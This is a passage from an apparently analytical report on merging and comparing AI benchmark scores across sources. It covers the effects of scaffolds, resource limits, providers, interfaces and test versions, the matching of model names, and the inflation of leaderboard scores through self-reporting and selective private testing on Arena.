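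Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models through three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points, or four tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so two scaffolds with similar scores can have very different running costs.

One possible explanation is that newer models need less help from scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%. Scores have less room to differ near the top, but the spread also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.24. By September 2026, Vals AI, a testing company, had measured scores of 95% to 97% for several models with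 a minimal scaffold, which leaves almost no room for a better scaffold to raise them.

Starace's results suggest that task difficulty also matters. Excluding crashed runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the easier GAIA questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. So the finding that scaffolds hardly matter on a nearly solved benchmark may not hold for a new, difficult one, where evaluators most want to compare the leading models.

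How much the scaffold changes a score also depends on which scaffolds are compared. METR, Vats and Golev all compared scaffolds suited to coding. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of SWE-bench problems with SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% with a generalist one. An analyst who merges scores from two competent coding scaffolds may therefore see differences of a few points, but an unsuitable scaffold in one source could halve a model's score.

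Naming the harness doesn't always identify the scaffold. The standard harness for tau-bench includes four scaffolds, which evaluators choose between with a single setting. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% depending on that setting. The difference was four tasks out of 15 and not statistically significant, but either score could have been reported as "GPT-4o on tau-bench".

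### When a scaffold helps one model and not another

No single correction works when a scaffold affects models differently, and the database of Batzner and colleagues contains an example. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Replacing the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code had these effects:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
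|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |

Opus 4.1 lost only four tasks, which could be chance. But the two changes differ by 44 points, about three times the standard error of that difference, so the scaffolds very probably suit the two models differently.

Correcting for the average difference between two scaffolds can still put models in the wrong order. Suppose an in-house team uses CORE-Agent and copies Claude Code scores from a leaderboard. Across Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, scores are on average 13.3 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. The team subtracts 13.3 points from the leaderboard's score for Opus 4.5 and gets 64.4%. Its own result for Opus 4.1 is 51.1%, so Opus 4.5 appears to lead by 13 points. If the team had tested Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the model would have scored 9 points lower than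 Opus 4.1.

A larger benchmark wouldn't solve this. Hardy and colleagues divide the variation in agents' results into separate sources and calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here σ²_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, σ²_IM is the variance from models' strengths on particular tasks, σ²_MA is the variance from their fit with particular scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of scaffolds. The formula omits any effect a scaffold has on all models equally, since that leaves their order unchanged. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²_MA/n_a, which falls only if the evaluator adds scaffolds.

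Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine agent benchmarks from one leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

They also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark where scaffolds agreed best and where the Opus reversal occurred. It was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, but that estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) because the data include only two scaffolds for that benchmark.

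*Coding Agents Have Converged* provides only weak evidence that a scaffold's effect on scores doesn't depend on the model. It fits SWE-bench scores with one number for each model and one for each scaffold, and no interaction between them. This equation explains 98.9% of the variation, but it has 16 adjustable numbers and the data consist of only 20 combinations of 7 models and 10 scaffolds, so it would fit well even if interactions were substantial.

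Starace's experiment is better suited to the question because every model used every scaffold. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally, with or without the crashed runs. The clearest example involves the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. On the harder questions, switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 20 points and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 11.

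Zhang and colleagues also tested every combination of three models and three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The order of each pair of models reversed at least once between scaffolds. But they had chosen models with similar scores on an outside leaderboard, and one of the scaffolds was deliberately minimal, so the scaffold was likely to matter more than the model. Some of the reversals also depend on gaps of half a point, which is far too small to rank two models on 100 problems.

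### Memory, time limits and other resources

Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to a difference in how the two systems enforced resource limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded the recommendation even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

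The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure. This fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit. The model's score rose by 6 points between the strict limit and no limit.

Scores didn't change significantly with up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible before. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before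 writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

Memory can therefore favour particular models, as a scaffold can. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction across several Claude models but varied in size. It has not rigorously tested other developers' models. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

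Time limits can affect scores too. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day. They suspect this happens because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured this.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know that the test configurations match. It bases this advice on moderate differences in computing resources, which moved Terminal-Bench scores by just under 2 points. The threshold is too lenient for combining in-house results with outside results whose settings are unknown, because scores moved by 6 points across the full range of settings.

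### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro with the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares its results with developers' own figures and, for OpenAI's models, with runs using Codex:

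| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points when both use Terminus-2. Compared with Terminus-2, Codex raises GPT-5.4's score by 4 points and the scores of the two smaller models by 12 and 15, so using a common scaffold also changes the gaps between the scores of models from the same developer.

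Supporters of a common scaffold want to compare models using the same surrounding software. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard does this, and Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models. Evaluators who customise the scaffold for each model may tune it to the benchmark, raising the score without making the agent any better at other work. They may also put more effort into some models than others. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the rest.

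Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some of them. CAIS found that OpenAI's models consistently did better with Codex, by as much as 25 points for GPT-5. General-purpose scaffolds can also favour particular models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. A low score may therefore mean that the model works badly with that scaffold, and the evaluator could underestimate what it can do for a user with a more suitable one.

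Using each model's best scaffold is most justified when an evaluation aims to find out what AI can do at all. Someone assessing whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task needs to know how it performs with good tools, and Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier. This approach takes more engineering work and makes results harder to reproduce. METR's comparison also shows that using the developer's own product does not guarantee the highest score.

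Epoch AI's current default scaffold for SWE-bench Verified is a compromise: a simple loop with editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles. Epoch AI also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex alongside it. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits in February 2026. It re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from the default chart. Otherwise, its in-house scores would have had an offset between old and new models.

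Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as long as evaluators disclose it, but they also propose testing at least two models with at least two scaffolds each, which shows directly whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. Using two scaffolds instead of one doubles the number of runs, but evaluators could offset some of the cost by using fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of their full set of nine benchmarks at more than $47,000, and estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would rank models with a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

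Mixing the two approaches in a merge makes the comparison unfair. A developer that tests its own model with a plain scaffold and copies its rivals' best results from a leaderboard puts itself at a disadvantage. Taking the highest score for every model isn't fair either, because a less popular model may have had only one scaffold on SWE-bench's leaderboard, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nine.

A merged table can avoid much of this by listing combinations of model and scaffold, such as "GPT-5.4 with Codex", instead of models alone. In Hardy and colleagues' data, rankings of such combinations had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. The anchors then have to be combinations too, because a model that one source ran with Codex and the other with Terminus-2 doesn't link their scales.

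## Whether the same model was tested: providers and version drift

Even a label such as "GPT-5.4 with Codex" can refer to more than one system, because a model's name often doesn't specify its weights, the dated snapshot, the effort setting or the company that serves it. If two sources differ in any of these, their scores can differ even on the same test.

### What a model's name leaves open

One model name can cover several sets of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined published results from 30 organisations. In its data, "Llama 3.2" scores 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, according to Hugging Face, and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, another evaluator. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two may have tested different models. Companies that serve a model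 may also quantise it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory), which can change its answers.

Developers also update a model without changing its name. In October 2024, Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the old one. An identifier such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" specifies one snapshot, but a name without a date often refers to whichever snapshot the developer currently offers. Two evaluators who request the same name six months apart may therefore test different models.

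Reasoning models usually have an effort setting that controls how much they think before answering, and its levels have no standard meaning. The HAL team at Princeton University runs a leaderboard called *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, on which "high" gives non-OpenAI models 4,096 tokens for reasoning. By comparison, Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss 120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond.

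Some aggregators list each effort setting as a separate model. Doroshenko, whose newsletter ranks 1,064 entries using many leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 2031 at medium effort and 2022 at high effort. This small reversal could be noise, or it could arise because the two settings were tested on different benchmarks.

### The company that serves the model

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so many companies, known as providers, sell access to the same model. Evaluators connect to a provider directly or through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes their requests to a provider.

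Epoch AI tested how much the provider matters by running five open models on GPQA Diamond: gpt-oss 120B at all three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each combination. When a question produced an error, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and marked it wrong if the error persisted.

Scores differed between providers for every model, though some models varied more than others. For a model that scores around 80%, chance alone could separate two four-run averages by roughly 3 points. But Epoch AI also found specific faults:

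- Some providers refused requests that exceeded their rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- Some returned empty or incomplete answers before the model had reached its token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, which cut off long answers.
- Amazon Bedrock did not get the correct effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

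Less often, a response took longer than the ten minutes allowed, or the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Epoch AI left out providers whose limits were too low for a model to finish the test.

Such faults don't cost every model the same amount. If a share f of requests fails at random and the model would answer a share p of the questions correctly, its recorded score is

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-f)\,p$$

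If 10% of requests fail, a model that should score 80% gets 72%, and one that should score 60% gets 54%. These are losses of 0.44 and 0.25 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.1 log-odds per index point, the stronger model loses 4.4 index points and the weaker one 2.5, so no single correction fits both. Real failures may be spread less evenly across models, since a token limit mostly affects those that write long answers.

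Refused requests should affect published scores less than they did in this experiment, because Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before publishing a score on its own hub, and Artificial Analysis has a similar policy. An ignored effort setting is harder to notice because the answers look normal and no error message appears.

Apart from these errors, Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, a newer model, noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. This is a small sample, but other releases have also started with bugs that providers fixed over time. Evaluators want to test new models as soon as possible, which is when these bugs are most likely. A leaderboard score from launch week may therefore be lower than an in-house score from two months later, even if the weights are identical.

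The developer's own service is a natural reference, but evaluators may avoid it for private benchmarks because it often offers weaker data security than other providers. They can instead try to reproduce a known score through another provider before using that provider for new tests. Epoch AI describes this process as laborious and costly, and as one of the main reasons evaluating open models takes so long.

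### Two interfaces to the same model

A model can also perform differently depending on the interface, which determines the format of requests and what information they can carry. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, found this with its M2 model, which reasons between actions and builds on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface has no way to send that reasoning back to the model with the next request. MiniMax compared M2's scores with the earlier reasoning kept and discarded:

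| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 points |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 points |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 points |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 points |

The largest gap is on τ²-bench. At a slope of 0.1 per index point, it equals about 13 points of estimated capability, compared with only 1 point on SWE-bench Verified. A single correction for the whole source would therefore be wrong on most of these benchmarks, even for one model. The problem shouldn't arise on GPQA Diamond, because each question takes only one request.

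MiniMax recommends its own service for running M2, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But OpenAI also reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from switching to its newer Responses interface. Epoch AI says its hub uses Chat Completions for OpenAI models, so some of its scores could be slightly lower than OpenAI's own.

### When the test changes but keeps its name

Even if the model stays the same, version drift in the benchmark, harness or scaffold can make old and new scores incomparable. Dropped tasks are usually a minor problem, and an analyst can calculate their largest possible effect. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that scores 70% on those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

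Changes to the scaffold are harder to allow for. The SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard carries a warning that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of its scaffold are not necessarily comparable. Releases 1.x extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to 0 where possible, while releases 2.x receive commands through a tool-calling interface and leave the temperature at its default. The version number covers the whole software package, so a new number doesn't always mean that the test has changed.

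Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified evaluation to version 2.0.0 in February 2026, but the changelog doesn't include the size of the rise in scores. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a secondary account, lists GPT-5.1 at 68% on Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with 76.3% in OpenAI's report. This is a difference between two organisations' results, so it doesn't show how much Epoch AI's own scores changed.

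METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a more detailed account of such a change. METR increased its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and updated another 53. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect. These are some of the models' estimated time horizons, in minutes, before and after:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
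| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates have wide error margins, and most of those from version 1.1 fall within the version 1.0 margins. But mixing the versions can badly distort a comparison. GPT-5's time horizon is 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 in version 1.0 and 59 times in version 1.1. Dividing GPT-5's version 1.1 figure by GPT-4's version 1.0 figure gives a ratio of 25.

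METR also checked how much of the change came from the new software. It ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, it tested three models in both, and each had almost the same time horizon in Vivaria as in Inspect. METR concludes that most of the change came from chance and the updated task set.

### New scoring and re-based indexes

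Scores can also change because evaluators mark the same work differently. Artificial Analysis increased the time limit for checking answers on SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds because correct programs that ran slowly were failing. It has also had to replace the language models it used as graders when their developers retired them, so version drift can affect a benchmark through its grader.

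Two evaluators can also summarise repeated attempts differently. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, describes a software benchmark that now reports both pass@3, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in three attempts, and pass^3, the share it solves every time. If each attempt at every task has an independent 60% chance of success, then

$$\text{pass@3} = 1-0.4^3 = 93.6\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 3} = 0.6^3 = 21.6\%$$

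Both scores describe the same model on the same tasks. An analyst who sees only the benchmark's name and a percentage can't safely compare that percentage with one from another source.

Scores on a composite index can also change because its operator replaces whole benchmarks. Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with the first of these, version 4.0. They fell because Artificial Analysis had removed three benchmarks that no longer separated the leaders and added harder ones, not because the models had become worse. By contrast, version 4.1.1 mainly improved the grading, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings.

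Ratings also depend on which competitor sets the scale. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis fixed the rating of human experts at 1000 on GDPval-AA, its test of professional work. In September, it instead fixed the rating of a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. A GDPval-AA rating is therefore incomplete without the benchmark's version.

### Matching records that use different names

Before merging two sources, an analyst must decide which records refer to the same model. Reuel and colleagues' software first looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases, which can link "gpt-4" with "OpenAI GPT-4". If that fails, it ignores capitalisation and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" matches "mmlu pro". It then tries removing a short list of known endings, including those that mark quantised copies. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for human review.

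Reuel and colleagues checked the software's matches by hand for 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks. The software was correct for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If errors in the three fields were independent, about 66% of records would have all three right. The real share may be higher, because common names are probably easier to match. But the team refined its matching rules on the same collection of data, so accuracy may be lower for new sources.

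How closely model versions need to match depends on the comparison. The software files "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under GPT-4o but keeps the date in a separate field, so an analyst can compare either the model family or the exact snapshot. It also files quantised copies under the original model's name, which makes searching easier but is risky if the copies perform differently.

An incorrect match is especially harmful when the model is an anchor. Suppose an in-house team tested an old snapshot with a capability of 140, and a leaderboard tested a new one with a capability of 146 under the same name and in identical conditions. An analyst who treats the snapshots as one model will conclude that the leaderboard's scores are 6 points too high. If this is the only anchor, the analyst will subtract 6 points from every model on the leaderboard. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that places them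 all about five months too far behind. If there were also eight correct anchors of equal weight, the error would be about 0.7 points.

If the software misses a match and treats two records of one model as separate models, the analyst loses an anchor and the link between the sources becomes less precise. If that was the only anchor, the sources can't be linked at all. A missed match is still usually safer than a false one, because the analyst can see that a link is missing, while a false match produces a result that looks reliable but is wrong.

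The same applies to benchmarks, which the software matched least accurately. In one of Reuel and colleagues' examples, it attaches a description of the full 448-question GPQA to a score on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Merging scores from these two tests would create a false anchor.

Checking the important matches by hand is fairly practical. In Reuel and colleagues' data, only 1.8% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from more than one party, which leaves about 900 to check.

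### Which old scores to keep

An evaluator can keep an old score if a change to the evaluation could not have affected it. After version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, Epoch AI released three small updates and said it did not expect any of them to change existing scores. One corrected the count of reasoning tokens for Google's models, but it did not apply to any model Epoch AI had already tested. An evaluator can also keep an old score after rerunning several models under both versions and finding no meaningful difference.

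When only the grading has changed, the evaluator can regrade the saved answers without rerunning the model. Artificial Analysis did this for every model when CritPt's creators improved the physics benchmark's grading in November 2026. This also works for withdrawn models if someone saved their full answers, not just their scores.

Evaluations need to be rerun when the tasks, scaffold or limits have changed enough to affect what the model does. Testing a few models under both versions can show whether a single correction would be enough. It would not have been enough for METR, because some estimates fell by more than a third while others rose by more than half. Rerunning every model may still be too expensive, so METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out some that were far from the frontier at release, some that would have needed major scaffold changes, and some that were no longer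 available.

It is best to run any tests a model still needs before its provider withdraws it. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 snapshot before OpenAI retired those models, even though it had not finished moving to Inspect and had to use Vivaria. Withdrawal is less of a risk with open-weight models because evaluators can keep a copy of the weights. Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, to simulate the customer in τ²-Bench Telecom partly so that the same version would stay available.

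If a withdrawn model can't be rerun or regraded, its score should stay with the version of the test that produced it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its two versions separately. METR still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in one long-term trend, but marks those points on the chart. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* is stricter. Its model gallery shows "N/A" for any model with no published score on version 5.0 of the index, even if the model had a score on version 4.3.2.

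If an in-house team and a leaderboard both tested the withdrawn model on the same version of a benchmark, the old result can still help link the two sources' scores on that version. It can't be used to link the old version to the new one, because that requires models with scores on both versions.

Some withdrawals are temporary. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA with a rating of 1818, although Artificial Analysis noted that nobody could use it at the time. It was available for testing again by 8 July, when Google added it to the Android Bench leaderboard, according to Android Developers' *Changelog*.

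## Self-reported results and selective submission

A published score can be misleading even when two sources give the same test to the same model. A developer could make the number up, report a real score from an unusually favourable set-up, or run many tests and publish only the best result.

Rerunning the test helps distinguish these faults. Nobody will be able to reproduce an invented score. A second party can reproduce a score from a favourable set-up by copying that set-up. If they use a different one, the gap between the two scores is an ordinary source offset. A score picked as the best of many attempts will usually be lower on a rerun, even under identical settings, because it was partly due to luck.

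### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. It chose the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and took the published scores from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

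For each model, Epoch AI ran a z-test, which divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{x_{\text{developer}} - x_{\text{Epoch}}}{SE_{\text{Epoch}}}$$

OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so z is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or 0.55. If only chance separated the scores, a gap at least this large would occur 59% of the time. By the usual convention, a gap is significant if that probability is below 5%, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. The smallest gap the test could flag is therefore 1.96 times the standard error:

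| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

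None of the gaps is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. The small gaps are reassuring, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scores agree. With a standard error of 3.2 points, as for Opus 4.1, the test would miss a real inflation of 5 points about two times in three. Inflation would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or between 5.6 and 9 points for these models, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

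To look for evidence of agreement, an analyst can set a maximum tolerable gap in advance, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap is within that limit. None of the eight models passes with a limit of 3 points, and only Grok 4, whose interval runs from −3.4 to +4.4, passes with a limit of 5 points.

Looking at the models together is more informative. Without Mistral Large, six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1 point. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, but a general inflation of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

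The individual tests could also be more sensitive. Epoch AI's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, but both parties used the same 198. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, inconsistency between runs accounts for only about a third of the standard error after 16 runs, or 1 point out of 3. If the developer also averaged 16 runs, a test based on this smaller error could detect a gap of about 3 points. This advantage disappears if the developer ran the benchmark only once, because a single run has four times as much of this noise as an average of 16.

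Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly disagree. Anthropic's was 10 points higher, and Epoch AI's had an error of 3 points. The gap therefore has a z-score of 3.3, and chance would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The later test included only one model per developer, so it is weak evidence of how common such disagreements are among other models.

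Developers also have few ways to set up GPQA Diamond in their favour. Epoch AI mentions one, which is to ask each question many times and submit the most common answer. If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the most common of 11 answers will be correct 75% of the time. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had done this.

Developers have more room to pick a favourable set-up on agent tasks, because they can choose the scaffold, tools and number of attempts. Reiter (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose published score on SWE-bench Verified was much higher than the score from an outside rerun. But a favourable set-up doesn't have to be misleading. In the CAIS comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, most of the gap between OpenAI's figures and the common-scaffold results came from the scaffold, and a merged table can list the scaffold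 used for each result.

### The private tests on Arena

Selection is harder to detect because every published number can be real. The most detailed study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), examined Arena, where companies could test unreleased models under codenames, see the ratings privately and withdraw any model they chose not to release. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models to users less often than its rivals.

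Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles (votes between two models' answers) and 243 models. The public data left out private models, so between January and March 2025 the researchers collected another 5,864 battles from the site, about 150 a day. In each, they asked the models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes cast after a model reveals its identity, and the researchers also voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ratings.

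In the months before Meta released Llama 4, the main leaderboard had 27 private models that the researchers attributed to Meta. Google had ten and Amazon seven, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta.

Asking models to identify themselves is an imperfect method. Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model because they passed questions on to other companies' models. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta are based on four or fewer answers each, and another company's model could name Meta if it was built on Llama. But most of the attributions are based on many consistent answers, and Arena did not dispute the number in its published reply.

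### What the best of 27 gains

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest rating. Each rating equals the true value plus random noise. If F(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x standard deviations, the chance that all 27 ratings are below x is

$$F(x)^{27}$$

This equals one half when F(x) is about 0.975, at x = 1.95. The best variant therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.95 standard deviations above its true rating. The average excess is slightly larger, about 2.0, because the best score is occasionally much higher.

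To convert this into Arena points, an analyst needs the noise in one rating. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of the noise is roughly

$$\sigma \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. Multiplying by the expected excess gives the average inflation from choosing the luckiest variant:

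| Variants tested | Excess in standard deviations | After 1,000 votes | After 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of battles, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, and going from 27 to 50 adds only another quarter of a standard deviation.

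Real variants also differ in how much Arena's voters like them. If these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11, the combined standard deviation is √(15² + 11²), or 18.6 points. The best of 27 variants will then score, on average, about 37 points above the typical variant. About 24 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and the other 13 are luck that will disappear with new votes.

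The remaining 24 points may belong in Arena's ranking, because its voters do like the released model more. They become a problem when an analyst uses the rating to estimate general capability. If the variants were equally good at other tasks, the company has selected for a strength specific to Arena, and the rating will overstate the model's general ability no matter how many people vote.

### Experiments on the live leaderboard

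Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One received a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

The intervals around these ratings extend about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. Even so, a company could gain 17 points by publishing the higher of the two copies' ratings instead of the lower.

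The researchers then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They received ratings of 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance is less likely to explain a 38-point gap, but the researchers say they chose scores at the extremes, so luck probably contributed here too.

They also simulated the effect with more variants. The paper's main text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. The first estimate implies that variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second implies about 65. The Aya-Vision-32B result is roughly consistent with the lower figure, but two versions of one model are weak evidence for either.

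### Unequal access to users' data

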